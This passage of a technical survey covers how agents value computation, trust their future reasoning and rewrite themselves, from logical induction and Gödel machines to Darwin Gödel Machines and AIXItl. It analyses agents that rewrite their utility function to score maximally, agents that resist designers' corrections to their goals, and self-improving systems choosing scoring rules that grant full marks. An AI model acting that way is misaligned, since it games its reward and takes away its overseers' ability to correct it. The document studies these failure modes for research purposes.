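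An agent that plans ahead can work out whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its calculator prints "even" whatever the digit, and a 10% chance that the calculator works. It then expects to see "odd" 5% of the time. When that happens, it avoids a loss by taking the sure 10, so the test's expected gain in the current bet is only 0.5, and the test costs 2. But a single "odd" would also prove that the calculator works, which would make every later bet worth 3 more. This adds 0.15 for each later bet, so the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than ten bets still to come. The agent needs more than 130 if it gives the calculator only a 1% chance of working, and no number is enough if it gives the calculator no chance.

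Planning of this kind doesn't always lead to enough exploration. As Leike and colleagues explain, one wrong act can sometimes do permanent damage, so an agent that chooses optimally by its own beliefs will avoid acts it considers dangerous. If it is mistaken about the danger, it may never learn otherwise. They use Thompson sampling instead. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its current credence in it, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. At first, the agent with the doubtful calculator would act about one time in ten as if the calculator worked, and so would test it.

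Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent in a shared environment uses Thompson sampling over their class of hypotheses, the probability that each is within any given margin of its best response approaches 1 over time. The agents don't have to know the rules of the game at the start, or even that there are other players. This is much stronger than self-consistency, but it only describes the long run, and it still requires a reflective oracle. The standard also compares an agent with the best it could do from its present situation. An agent that has ruined its prospects by exploring could therefore meet the standard easily, because its later actions would make no difference.

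### Trusting beliefs the agent doesn't have yet

The value of 18 for computing first is based on the assumption that the agent will be right to act on what it believes afterwards. An agent that expected its calculations to mislead it would have no reason to run them. To value a computation, an agent therefore needs some trust in beliefs it doesn't have yet. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) prove that a reasoner can have this trust without paradox.

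"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The algorithm revises these probabilities day by day, while a separate slow process proves theorems. The probabilities work like market prices for shares that pay 1 dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of ½. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a reasonably fast program can carry out makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. In a problem like Savage's, a logical inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7, provided the digits really are hard to predict. If its probabilities stayed too high or too low, traders could keep profiting from the error.

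Setting the prices is a fixed-point problem much like v = T(v), because the traders react to the prices, which must be set to account for that reaction. Garrabrant and colleagues require every trading strategy to respond continuously to prices. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a set of prices at which the traders' combined strategy can't gain anything, whichever statements turn out to be true. The algorithm approximates these prices by trying one set after another until the combined strategy could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

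Two of the results concern the reasoner's later beliefs. First, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that a logical inductor doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong, on the whole, in any particular direction. Likewise, in the bet on π, the agent's present probability of ½ is the average of the 1 and the 0 it may have after computing. Second, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%, even if it now thinks the statement unlikely.

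The second result needs a restriction because of statements like "on a certain later day, the reasoner will give this statement a probability below ½". A share in it pays 1 dollar if the share's later price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so it is another form of the self-refuting option. If the reasoner supposes that the statement's later probability will be exactly ½, the statement must be false, and the reasoner gives it a probability near 0. If the reasoner supposes only that the later probability will be very close to ½, it gives the statement a probability of about ½. The theorem therefore holds only if the reasoner consults its later beliefs with limited precision. This blurs the sharp threshold that causes the paradox, as the gradual drop did for the payoff.

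These results hold in the limit, as the number of days grows. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the bounds on how quickly the results begin to hold are poor, so an agent can't use the theorems to work out how far to trust next week's beliefs. The researchers also say that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't "think about what to think about". The agent's trust in its later reasoning is inductive and doesn't rest on a proof that this reasoning will be sound.

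Logical inductors have another advantage over an agent that must spend resources on its computations. The process that proves theorems runs regardless of what the inductor believes, so it will eventually expose a mistake about any statement it can prove or disprove. The agent that assigns computing a value of 0 decides which calculations to run, so it never runs the calculation that would correct this value.

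### Predicting what more computing power is worth

An agent may also have to value computing power it doesn't have. It can't simulate what it would decide with that power, because the simulation would need the extra power to run at full speed. A slower simulation doesn't help if the world changes before it finishes. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposes that the agent learn to predict the values it will obtain, instead of calculating them by looking ahead.

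At each step, Hibbard's agent looks back at its earlier acts and adds up the utility that followed each one, giving less weight to utility that came later. It then scales up each sum to allow for the future it hasn't seen. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the utilities after an act were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. Dividing by 1 − (½)³ = 0.875 gives 0.8, which would be the weighted total if utility continued forever at the same weighted average.

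The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations of the world. It then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs. This program models both the environment and the agent's own values. The agent uses it to predict a value for each possible next act and takes the act with the highest predicted value. If better results followed past gains in memory or speed, the model can predict that further gains will be worthwhile. Hibbard compares this to a study of chess programs by Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and how strongly it plays. Programmers can use such a relation to estimate the strength of an improved program before building it.

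Hibbard's agent in effect applies T as it goes along, by comparing predictions with the values that followed, so it doesn't have to solve v = T(v) in advance. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, says there is no circularity, because a limited agent learns only an approximate model of itself from a limited history. The definition would be circular if the agent's utility function depended on its current model, because that model depends on the recorded values, which depend on the utility function. In the earlier paper, Hibbard avoids this by defining the utility function using a model from a previous time step. Each model then depends on an older one, back to the agent's starting point, and none depends on itself.

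The design doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. Since the agent always takes the act with the highest predicted value, it may never try an upgrade that it underrates. Hibbard suggests that the agent could partly remedy this by learning from improvements it sees in other agents, because a short program will tend to explain those improvements and the agent's own in the same way. A pattern learned from small upgrades may also not hold for large ones. Finding the best program takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the record, so a real agent would have to approximate this too.

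### Choosing among fixed points

If several valuations are self-consistent, an agent could choose the best one. This is the central idea of fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Demski, Garrabrant and other agent foundations researchers have worked on. It is meant for situations in which an agent's beliefs affect what happens.

The agent starts with a function b that takes any probabilities p it might adopt and returns the probabilities b(p) that would be accurate if it adopted p. Under FixDT, the agent must adopt probabilities that would be accurate once adopted, so b(p) = p, and among these it must choose the ones with the highest expected utility. If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one p satisfies b(p) = p.

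Actions can then be a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose the agent in the bet on π computes the digit whenever it firmly predicts it will, and bets blind whenever it predicts it won't. Both predictions are self-consistent. The first leads to 18 on average and the second to 15, so FixDT selects the first. The agent doesn't need a separate list of acts, because an act is a part of the world that depends on its beliefs.

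Even the best self-consistent belief can lead to worse results than an inaccurate one. Suppose an athlete's chance of making a jump is 0.2 plus two thirds of their confidence. The only accurate confidence is 60%, which gives a 60% chance of success. An athlete who was 90% confident would be wrong, but would succeed 80% of the time. FixDT rules out 90% confidence because it isn't a fixed point.

The larger problem is how the agent could learn the function b. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about b in the bet on π. The true one has both the good and the bad prediction as fixed points, while the false one moves any prediction halfway towards the bad one. If the agent gives enough weight to the false hypothesis, the good prediction is no longer a fixed point of its overall beliefs. The agent then predicts that it will bet blind, and does so. Both hypotheses give the same result in that case,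 so the agent never sees evidence against the false one. It has the same problem as the agent that rated computing at 0.

Some fixed points are also easier to learn than others. A motor might run 70% of the time if the agent predicts 60%, 50% if it predicts 50%, and 30% if it predicts 40%. A prediction of 50% is then accurate, but if the agent is slightly off, learning from the results moves its prediction further from 50%. A fixed point that attracts nearby predictions is much easier to learn, but it may lead to much worse outcomes. For example, forecasts of bank failures can frighten depositors, so that more banks fail than forecast, and each honest correction raises the next forecast. A forecaster could deliberately understate the danger, but its numbers would no longer be its real probabilities, and readers who noticed could adjust them back up.

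Critics of this pessimism argue that FixDT is no worse off than other theories, because any agent might miss a very good act that it has no reason to try. Nobody expects a decision theory to discover that some absurd ritual would bring about paradise. Some critics would accept a theory that learns only the attracting fixed points. Another suggestion is to search for the rest. If an agent's beliefs move outwards everywhere along the edge of some region, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can adopt it to see whether it is real. Defenders of the pessimistic view reply that in a market of hypotheses, a hypothesis that keeps pointing to a repelling fixed point earns no reliable profit and eventually loses its influence. They also point out that an agent that obeys the first demand can only adopt fixed points it already believes in, so exploration can't directly confirm one that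 it has ruled out. They accept that this limitation may be unavoidable for any agent whose beliefs affect what it sees.

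## Can an agent that reasons about its own code do without levels?

Most of the agents so far can revise the numbers in their valuations, but not the programs that use those numbers. An agent that can also rewrite its program can choose to change how it thinks, as well as to bet or compute. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He claims that such an agent needs no tower of levels. The agent is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

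### How the machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine.

The proofs start from axioms that the designer writes into the program. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others state what the machine gains from its inputs, what it loses by running each instruction, and what the designer knows about the environment, which may be very little. The axioms also include the usual ones of arithmetic and probability, a description of the machine's initial memory, and a definition of its utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Because the initial memory contains the program, the program has to contain a description of itself. Schmidhuber says this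 is possible because a program can include instructions for printing its own code.

The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what the machine has just read in its own memory, so they can't insert an incorrect step. They can also propose new code. The machine switches to the new code if it finds a proof that

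u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the machine's expected utility, and t lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. The new code can overwrite almost everything, including the searcher. It can even replace the utility function, provided the replacement is better according to the old one.

### What the comparison counts

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps running its present code, which continues the search. The right-hand side therefore includes all the resources the rest of the search would use and everything it would find.

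Suppose a machine has 100 bets on π left. It earns 15 a bet by betting blind and spends 1 of that on its search, which leaves 14. It is considering a rewrite that would earn 18 a bet by computing every digit and would end the search. If it searched for another ten bets, it would find a rewrite that earns 19 a bet and also ends the search. Switching now is worth 100 × 18 = 1,800, and not switching is worth 10 × 14 + 90 × 19 = 1,850. Switching now isn't worth more, so a machine with true axioms can't prove that it is and will keep searching. With 30 bets left, switching is worth 30 × 18 = 540 and not switching is worth 10 × 14 + 20 × 19 = 520, so the machine should switch.

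In the regress of Ortega and colleagues, each level left out the resources that its own computation used. The Gödel machine's utility counts the resources used by every instruction, including those of the proof search. It also accounts for later rewrites, because whatever the new code would do, including rewriting itself again, affects the reward that the machine can expect from switching. One proof therefore covers all of it. Schmidhuber describes the levels as "collapsed into one" in this sense.

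The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly, because it only needs to determine which is larger. For example, a rewrite might compute every digit but leave the search as it is. The machine would then earn 3 more on each bet until the search found something better, and the same as before from then on. It could work this out without predicting what the search would find. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In his example, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. An agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now.

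### Optimal compared with what?

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that, in one sense, a machine that takes the first rewrite it can justify does not settle for a mediocre one. If the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine makes a rewrite, starting it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine must first prove that switching is better than waiting, and the utility of waiting already accounts for every alternative that the searcher would produce later. If one of them were worth the wait, the machine could not have proved that switching was better.

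However, the theorem's guarantee depends on the searcher. With 30 bets left, there might be a rewrite worth 19.5 a bet that the searcher would find only after 40 more bets. The comparison rightly excludes it, because this machine would never find it, but a machine with a different searcher might have found it at once.

The theorem is also relative to the utility function and the axioms, and consistent axioms can still be false. If they implied that the digit was always odd, the machine could prove that it should take the sure 10 every time, like the earlier agent that believed this without good reason.

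The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the usefulness of a rewrite may be one of them. In other cases a proof exists but would take longer to find than the machine's lifetime. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, because programmers constantly adopt changes they have tested but could not prove to be improvements.

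The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to probabilities fixed by the designer. It finds a proof in at most a constant multiple of the time that the right proof-writing program would need alone, but the constant can be enormous. If there are 50 equally likely instructions, a program of ten instructions has a probability of 50⁻¹⁰, and the searcher may take about 10¹⁷ times as long as that program would alone. The machine can replace its searcher with a better one, unlike Hutter's AIXItl, a related design with a fixed proof search, but it has to find the first improvement using the initial searcher.

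Here, an agent's boundary means the part of its procedure that it uses without having evaluated it. For a new Gödel machine, the boundary includes the searcher and the searcher's share of time. If the search never finds anything, the machine in the example ends up with 1,400 from its 100 bets, when it could have had 1,500 by not searching. Its utility function counts this loss, but the machine can stop searching only after proving that it should. The machine's procedure no longer has levels, but its proofs now have to deal with them.

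### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is beneficial. But a faster search helps only if the rewrites it leads to are good. If the searcher could prove something false, the machine might only make a harmful rewrite sooner. To rule this out, the machine has to reason from "the searcher will have proved that this rewrite is better" to "this rewrite is better", for rewrites that haven't been found yet.

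Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, makes this step difficult. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let S be any statement. The theorem is that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. So T can prove that its proofs of S are reliable only when it can prove S itself. A system that could prove all its proofs reliable would have to include proofs of "0 = 1", and would therefore prove that 0 = 1.

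The argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it proves L, and from these two facts it can prove S. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". If T also proves "if T proves S, then S", it can combine the two to prove "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L and, by the earlier reasoning, S.

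*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what this means for agents that build other agents. An agent tiles if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, and so on (LessWrong, *tiling agents*). Suppose an agent takes only actions it can prove safe in T, and considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that its successor will take only actions that T proves safe. But it can't conclude that those actions will be safe, because it would have to assume that whatever T proves is true. If it knew which actions the successor would take, it could check each proof itself, but then it would already have done the successor's thinking. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

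The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T if T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. So it can trust a successor that reasons less well than it does, but not one that reasons equally well. The same applies to the agent's own later self. A deadline doesn't remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and time.

### The procrastination paradox

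The procrastination paradox shows how an agent can go wrong if it trusts its later self without proof. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it makes no difference when. It may leave the button for later if it can prove that the button will get pressed. The agent reasons that its later self, which runs the same code, will either press the button or prove that a still later self will press it. If it trusts that proof, it can conclude in both cases that the button will get pressed, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

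The earlier equation V = max{15, V} had a similar fault, since it let an agent wait forever for 100. Here too, even a small penalty for delay removes the problem, because pressing the button now is then better than pressing it one step later. A known last step also removes it.

One way around the Löbian obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's, but this works for only a limited number of generations. If the first agent's system allows a chain of ten weaker ones, the last agent in the chain can't approve another successor this way.

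A second repair lets all the agents use the same system, but its guarantee covers only a finite stretch of time. Each agent has to prove that things will go well for k steps, and it trusts its successor's proofs only for k − 1 steps. The system leaves the number k unspecified. The agents can't put off pressing the button forever, because each delay uses up a step.

A third approach is to give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. Logical inductors can also trust their later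 beliefs, though only in the limit.

### Perfect agents that can change themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) leaves proofs aside and assumes that the agent knows what every rewrite would do. At each step, the agent chooses an act, along with the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. (The argument from Cantor that caused a problem for Lipman's list also shows that a policy can't choose among all possible policies, so some are unavailable.) Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. The agent discounts the future by multiplying a utility by a factor γ for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10, the highest possible total.

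Whether this freedom does harm depends on how the agent values the future.

| Type of agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Wants to |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

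In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent does this at once because it expects the change to give it the maximum of 10 however it plays. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before whether or not it makes the change, so it is indifferent between the two and may ruin its play by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the change would make it stop trying to win, judges that outcome by its present utility function, and leaves the bug alone.

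Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are just as good by the original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present utility function. They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic valuation measures the same thing as their standard of performance. The theorem also establishes that these agents perform well however they break ties. It covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a new policy could be terrible in situations that never come up.

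"Harmless" here means harmless according to the agent's original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues also warn that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore. The earlier agent that rated computing at 0 could correct that rating by computing occasionally, but it considers the habit a waste. If it can rewrite itself, it will delete the habit and keep the false rating permanently.

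### Small errors that grow

An agent that limits its thinking won't always find the best option. In the two-bit bet, the agent that looked one step ahead got 15 when it could have got 18. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the realistic valuation but give the agent one of four flaws. The table shows the most that each agent can lose, counted from step t onwards. The examples use an error ε of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, which means the agent can lose at most 10.

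| Type of agent | Flaw | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimiser | Its first choice may be worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but at most 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.24 at step 31, 10 from step 67 |
| Misaligned | Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Ignorant | Its probabilities are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
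| Impatient | It uses γ when the correct factor is a higher number, g | About (2gᵏ − 1)/(1 − g) | 87 out of 100, if g = 0.99 |

In the last row, k is the number of steps γ takes to halve a utility's weight, about 6.6 for γ = 0.9.

Only the imperfect optimiser can get worse over time. It may accept any rewrite that looks less than 0.01 worse than the best one at the time. Suppose it switches to a program that chooses perfectly for 66 steps and then makes the worst possible choice forever. From step 67 on, it loses the full 10, but at the start it discounts this loss to 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within its margin of error. With a lower γ, the decline can be faster. An agent that stayed within this margin at every step could never lose more than 0.01 from any step onwards, but the rewritten program doesn't.

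The other three agents always choose the best option according to what they know. They won't adopt a program that looks worse to them, so the bound on their losses stays the same, though it can still be high. The impatient agent would rather get a utility of 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards than get nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. With the correct discount factor, the first option is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

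These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every imperfect optimiser will decline like this. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. Someone who really discounted the future at the agent's own rate would have no reason to worry, because the loss is tiny when viewed from the start. The loss matters if the designers care about the long run and added the discount only to make the calculations manageable.

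Tětek and colleagues doubt that the agent in their model could protect itself by taking its own errors into account, because its reasoning about those errors would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more accurately about its limits than about the rest of the world would be more reluctant to change itself.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

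Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace proofs with tests. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help, since even a useful tool may confuse an agent that isn't used to it. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a program that uses a language model to write code, including changes to its own code. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and its value is the share it solves.

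The DGM keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. It favours versions with high scores and few successors when choosing which to modify next, but every version has some chance of being chosen. This exploration protects the DGM from ruling out a version too early. In one run, the score fell twice along the line of versions that led to the best final one.

After 80 rounds, the DGM's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. When Zhang and colleagues had the original version make all the changes, the scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The improved version also did better with models that the DGM hadn't used. With a later model from the same developer, it solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original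 version.

The language model, the tests, the archive and the rule for choosing what to modify all stay fixed. The DGM also doesn't count the resources its search uses. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, but this doesn't lower any version's score. A Gödel machine would have weighed that time against what it could gain.

The DGM assumes that a version that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues dispute this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in October 2025). Their system values a version by the combined success rate of that version and all its descendants. Suppose version A solves 4 tasks out of 10 and its descendants solve 30 out of 40, while version B solves 6 out of 10 and its descendants 14 out of 40. B scores higher on its own, but A's value is 34/50 = 0.68 and B's is only 20/50 = 0.40, so the system is more likely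 to build on A. This resembles the optimality equation, in which a computation's value can come entirely from what the agent can do afterwards.

On the two sets of tasks, this measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with how productive a version was in the long run. The measures used by two earlier systems, including the DGM, reached 0.44 at most. The best version solved 56.67% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% and 53.33% for the earlier systems, and the search took less than half the computing time of the DGM's. The language model and the tests again stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing which version to modify or test.

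Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of what a version's descendants will achieve could do whatever a Gödel machine would do. But the proof assumes that the Gödel machine uses no resources to find its proofs, that every change uses the same amount of resources, and that only the final version matters. Schmidhuber was able to do without levels because he counted the resources used by the proof search.

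### An improver that can improve itself

The DGM uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to choose what to improve based on a version's test results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, note that a further system for improving this procedure would itself need improving, which leads to "an infinite regress of meta-levels". Their answer, which is close to Schmidhuber's, is a hyperagent, a single program in which one part carries out tasks and another part modifies the program, including itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes an earlier system called Gödel Agent that changes its own code while running. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) counts both Gödel Agent and hyperagents as systems that can edit their method of making changes.

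Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table shows the median scores from five runs on new tasks. The highest possible score for the predictions is 1.

| System | Predicting acceptance | Training a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
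| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting program scored 0 on the papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right format. The difference between hyperagents and the adapted DGM isn't statistically significant. On the full Polyglot set, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the DGM's final score. These results suggest that an editable improver can replace adaptation by hand, but they are weaker evidence that it performs better.

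Zhang and colleagues also took improvers that had developed on these two tasks and had them improve a program for grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. These improvers made substantial progress within 50 rounds, while the original improver typically made none. They had acquired general habits, such as recording what they had tried and how well it had worked.

A hyperagent never puts a separate value on its improver. The system selects programs mainly by their scores on the tasks, so a good improver survives only if the programs it produces score well. The scoring, the tasks and the language models were fixed, and the main experiments also fixed the rule for choosing which program to modify. Zhang and colleagues say that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change these rules as well. But if it judged a new scoring rule by the scores it would get under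 that rule, it would do best to choose a rule that gave it full marks, like the hedonistic chess player. It could avoid this by judging the new rule by the old one, as a Gödel machine does with its utility function, and the old rule would then be part of its boundary.

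## Can programs that rate themselves guarantee the best decision within a budget?

A designer can run many programs side by side and have each one rate its own prospects, instead of letting one program rewrite itself. The agent then follows the program with the highest rating. Because the programs supply the ratings, the agent needs no higher level to work them out, but it needs some way to prevent inflated ratings.

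### AIXI on a budget

AIXI, Hutter's agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could be producing its observations. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more, and drops programs that contradict its observations. It then takes the act with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. No computer can do this, but a program can approach AIXI's choice in the limit, as with reflective oracles. AIXI also has no reason to ration its thinking. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes trying to build a version of AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a limited reasoner. He gave up because there was little of interest to say about an adviser with AIXI's computing power.

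Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes AIXItl, a version of AIXI with a budget, which goes back to his report *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The t limits computing time per step, and the l limits the length of a program in bits. The candidate programs in AIXItl are complete agents, which can choose their acts by any method. Hutter rejects the alternative of limiting the programs that model the environment and then planning by brute force, because the result is only sure to beat other brute-force planners, and a brute-force chess program with a reasonable amount of time plays badly.

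At each step, every candidate program outputs an act and a number w, its rating of itself. The rating estimates V, the total reward that AIXI would expect if that candidate controlled the agent from then on. AIXItl performs the act of the candidate with the highest w. It can't use V because V is incomputable.

A candidate could win every time by outputting an enormous rating w. Hutter therefore admits a candidate only if there is a proof that it never overrates itself, meaning that w ≤ V after every possible history. Before it first acts, AIXItl writes out every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a third limit. It keeps the strings that prove this about some program, and discards any program longer than l bits. At every step, it runs each remaining program for up to t units of time. A program that hasn't produced an output by then gets a rating of 0, which is never too high because no reward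 is negative.

### Three programs, one of them boastful

This version of the earlier bet on π replaces the digit with a hidden fair coin, because AIXI would work out the digit without reducing its payoff. The gamble pays 30 on heads, the sure payment is 10, and looking at the coin first reduces the payoff by 2.

| Program | What it does | Rating w | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Takes the sure 10 | 10 | 10 |
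| Careful | Looks, then takes the better option | 16 | 18 |
| Boastful | Gambles without looking | 30 | 15 |

If AIXItl admitted all three programs, the boastful program would win and the agent would get 15 on average. But the boastful program overrates itself, so true axioms can't prove that it doesn't, and AIXItl leaves it out. The careful program then wins with 16, and the agent gets 18.

The careful program's rating is 2 too low, which Hutter allows. If he required exact ratings, a program would have to compute V. A low rating is much easier to justify, because a program can add up the expected reward over the environments it has examined so far and stop. The environments it hasn't reached can only add to the total. With enough time, a program can bring such a rating arbitrarily close to the best possible value. Unlike a self-consistent valuation, which has to equal the results it produces,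 these ratings only have to stay at or below them.

On a limited budget, low ratings can still lead to bad decisions. If the careful program could justify a rating of only 9 in the time available, the cautious program would win with its rating of 10, and the agent would lose 8 on average.

### What the theorem compares

Hutter's theorem covers every program of at most l bits that answers within time t and has a short enough proof that it never overrates itself. After any history, AIXItl acts on a rating at least as high as that of any such program, because it runs all of them and follows the one with the highest rating.

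However, the theorem compares ratings, not rewards. Suppose the careful program rates itself at 16 before it looks at the coin and at 0 afterwards. Both ratings are valid, since neither is above the true value. AIXItl first follows this program and pays the fee, then switches to the cautious program, which rates the sure payment at its remaining value of 8. The agent gets 8 whichever way the coin fell, although the winning rating was 16 and it could have had 10 without looking. This is less likely with larger limits, because AIXItl will usually have admitted another program that can justify a high rating after seeing heads. Hutter says only that one might interpret the comparison of ratings as an approximation to a comparison of expected rewards. He also points out that a program may be unable to continue what another program started, just as a chess player would struggle to take over a stranger's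 game.

The computation time per step is proportional to 2ˡ × t, because there are about 2ˡ programs to run. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of 13 characters of text, and running each for a millionth of a second would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, since the number of strings doubles with every bit of l_P, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. By 2002, Hutter had found a way to avoid the factor 2ˡ, but it makes the fixed computation at the start even longer.

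AIXItl therefore doesn't guarantee the best decision within its own budget. It uses about 2ˡ times as much time to match the ratings of programs limited to time t per step. Hutter would have liked an agent that kept to time t and was at least as good as every other program with that limit, but he warns that such an agent may not exist.

The theorem also doesn't cover programs that choose well but can't justify their choices. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated program could choose well without some justification, but he admits that it may be impossible to turn that justification into a provable rating in a reasonable time. There are also programs that never overrate themselves but have no proof of this, or only a very long one. A program can make the proof easier by checking its rating at each step and outputting 0 whenever the check fails.

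AIXItl takes as given its three limits, its axioms, its weights on environments and its exhaustive search for proofs. It does not evaluate whether the search was worth the computation it used. Hutter concedes that he seems to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level".

Low ratings are also a problem in later work on AIXI. Wyeth studied a variant that uses a reflective oracle to predict its own later acts. His example is an agent that swims very well and wants to reach another island, but isn't certain that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. It may never jump in, and so never learn that it would have swum. Wyeth proposed a theorem that the variant chooses almost as well as possible if it trusts itself enough. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of acts it doesn't take.

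### Testing promises instead of proving them

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) judge ratings by results rather than by proofs. Their agent faces a series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward.

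They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. One is that it must not overestimate in the long run. The average of

estimate − reward

over all the problems so far must end up at or below 0. The other condition concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. The agent must test such a hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The sum of reward − promise over these tests is the hypothesis's record, and the agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

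Neither condition achieves much alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, however badly it chooses. If it always estimates 1 instead, it never has to test a hypothesis, because none can give a higher estimate.

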